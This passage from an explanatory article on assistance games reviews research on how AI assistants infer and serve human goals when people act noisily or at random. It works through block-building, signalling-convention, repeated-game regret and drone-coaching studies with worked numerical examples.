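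Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and they broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

### When a correction is an accident

Whether that response helps depends on how often people break blocks by accident. In an invented example, the assistant is 80% sure that a wall is the right height when the human breaks a block at the top. If the wall were too high, she would do this 20% of the time. If she breaks a correct block 1% of the time, the odds that the wall is too high rise from 1:4 to 5:1, and removing another top block is worth 0.67. At 5%, the odds become even, and removing another block is worth nothing.

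AssistanceZero can handle a human who acts at random if the simulated human it trains with does too. Unlike the planner in the cooking game, it doesn't require the human's choices to depend on Q-values, so a designer could also train it with an ε-greedy human. A human model trained on recordings of players can also learn their systematic errors, because the researchers knew which house each player was trying to build.

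To get more training data from 18 recorded games, Laidlaw and colleagues randomly swapped the kinds of block in the recordings and changed the goal and the player's actions to match. This improved the human model's predictions, but it also averaged out any tendency to use a particular material. If a player kept reaching for oak out of habit, as the human in the kitchen did for bread, the model could not represent this, and an assistant trained with it could mistake the habit for a preference.

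The study includes no humans who are still learning what they want. Every player could see the finished house, so nobody built a wall to find out whether they liked it.

### One round of reasoning about teaching

The piKL human plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so her planning gives her no reason to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac include teaching but limit the reasoning enough for a robot to do it while it works. Their full chain has four players:

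1. A literal human works alone towards each goal, with Boltzmann noise.
2. A simple robot expects this human, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and responds with noise of its own.
3. A pedagogic human picks the action that gets the most out of the simple robot.
4. The real robot expects the pedagogic human and chooses its best response.

No further rounds are needed in games where each goal has its own signal and using that signal loses no reward. The pair then earns as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The algorithm checks both conditions before recommending anything.

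The proof requires a perfectly rational human, so a noisy one may signal less clearly. In the earlier block-building example, a correct block is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that the human wants the first shape, with both new blocks at the side, so the simple robot prefers to build the second shape whatever she does. If the robot never erred, she would have no reason to signal. But with a β of 1, the robot is noisy and follows a block at the side with another one there 34% of the time. As a result, placing a block at the side is worth 0.92 more than placing it at the top for a human who wants the first shape, and 0.44 less for one who wants the second.

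How well the signal works then depends on her own β. If it is 5, a block at the side makes the real robot 71% sure of the first shape. If it is 1, the robot is only 31% sure and builds the wrong one. The signal changes the robot's decision only if her β is above about 2.7. If the simple robot had a β of 10 instead, it would err so rarely that the right signal would be worth only 0.0025 to her, and she would need a β of about 545. (These figures are arithmetic from the payoffs and formulas in the paper.)

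If an ε-greedy human follows the convention and her random choices fall only on the side and the top, she earns 2 − ε on average with a robot that takes her signal as certain. A robot that always builds the likelier shape would earn 1.6 in this example, so the convention is better when ε is below 0.4.

The human's random actions may also be useless, such as placing a block far from the others. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave out such moves on the grounds that they are exponentially less likely. That is true of a Boltzmann human, but an ε-greedy human makes them as often as any other wrong move. The convention assigns no goal to these moves. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest that a robot would typically lose confidence and do nothing, which is cautious, but the guarantee then no longer holds.

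### Learning together over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't assume that the players in their repeated game start with a shared convention. The researchers measure success by assistance regret after T rounds:

regret = α × (reward of the best fixed pair of rules) − (reward earned).

One rule maps the human's preferences to her actions, and the other maps her actions to responses. The best pair of rules is chosen in hindsight, and α is set to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, which is the limit for efficient algorithms.

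In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' solution, the human runs a planner that proposes a rule for each player, based on her preferences so far. She follows her own rule even if the assistant hasn't learned its rule yet. The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action and needs to know only its own options and the rewards. The total regret is at most the planner's regret plus what the players lose while the assistant adapts to new rules, so the researchers designed the planner to change its rules rarely.

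Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret then grows no faster than T^(3/4) over T rounds. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree on a code beforehand, one player can spell out each new rule to the other with a sequence of actions. The regret then grows as √T, so halving the average regret takes only four times as many rounds.

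The theorems don't cover a human who sometimes acts at random, but the first result can be extended to her. Suppose that in each round she ignores her rule with probability ε and acts at random, independently of everything else. She still follows the planner in a share 1 − ε of the rounds, and the assistant's learning guarantee holds whatever she does. Since rewards are never negative, the pair earns at least (1 − ε) × 63% of the best fixed pair's reward in the long run, or about 57% if ε = 0.1.

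The code is more fragile. With four human actions and ten possible responses to each, the assistant could follow any of 10,000 rules, so a fixed-length code needs at least seven actions to specify one. At ε = 0.1, the human gets at least one of the seven wrong 42% of the time, and the assistant may then follow the wrong rule until her next message. The players would need a longer code that can correct errors.

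A person who doesn't run the planner and only responds to what the assistant has been doing would depart further from the assumptions. The person and the assistant could then settle on a poor convention, like the inferior fixed point in the three-signal kitchen.

All these guarantees also require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning can fail if an opponent chooses each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. In their example, the human's actions serve only as signals, and the assistant earns 1 if it guesses her preference. There are N preferences but only N − 1 signals. A fixed pair of strategies can give every preference except the rarest its own signal, and so earns at least (N − 1)/N per round on average. But the two players randomise separately, so in each round there is some preference they would get right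 at most half the time, and the opponent picks it. With three preferences and two signals, they therefore average at least 1/6 less per round than the best fixed pair, however long they play.

This bound compares the players' reward with the full reward of the best pair. By the same argument, even 63% of that reward is unattainable once there are at least five preferences and four signals, since 0.63 × 4/5 is slightly more than one half. The guarantee also doesn't cover a learning human, because what she wants next may depend on what the assistant has served her. But she isn't trying to defeat the assistant, so the impossibility result doesn't rule out helping her.

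### Conversation and coaching

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots the way they trained their building assistant. The actions would be messages, and the goals would be written task descriptions. One language model would play the human, and another would judge whether the goal was met. The assistant would have an incentive to ask questions. Deceiving the simulated human would not increase its reward, because the judge would be given the task description.

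*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a conversational assistance game of this kind. It also assumes a fixed model of the user, but deliberately tests the assistant with a simulated user who differs from that model. This is more realistic than testing an assistant with the human model it trained on, although it covers only the differences that the researchers built in.

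An assistant can also avoid inferring the goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a language model to write the parts of a program that are easy to predict and leave the important design decisions to the human. The method selects the longest completion whose likelihood under a language model stays above a threshold. Because the assistant doesn't infer a goal, a slip by the human can't mislead it about what she wants. But it may complete a mistake that many programmers make, because such a mistake is also easy to predict.

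In all these models, the human's error rate doesn't fall with practice. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) models a drone pilot as a Boltzmann human whose β rises with her skill. An AI coach shares the controls and decides how much to intervene. The coach aims to improve how well she would fly without help, while she aims to fly well now, so unlike in an assistance game, they don't share a reward. During training, the simulated pilot may gain skill after a success or a failure, with probabilities that depend on her current skill.

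In a study with 33 people in a drone-racing simulator, 40 minutes with this coach reduced lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods. The result supports adapting help to the learner but is weak evidence for the Boltzmann model. Wang and colleagues say that accurately modeling learners at different skill levels is an open problem, and they designed their method so that others can replace the Boltzmann human with a better model.
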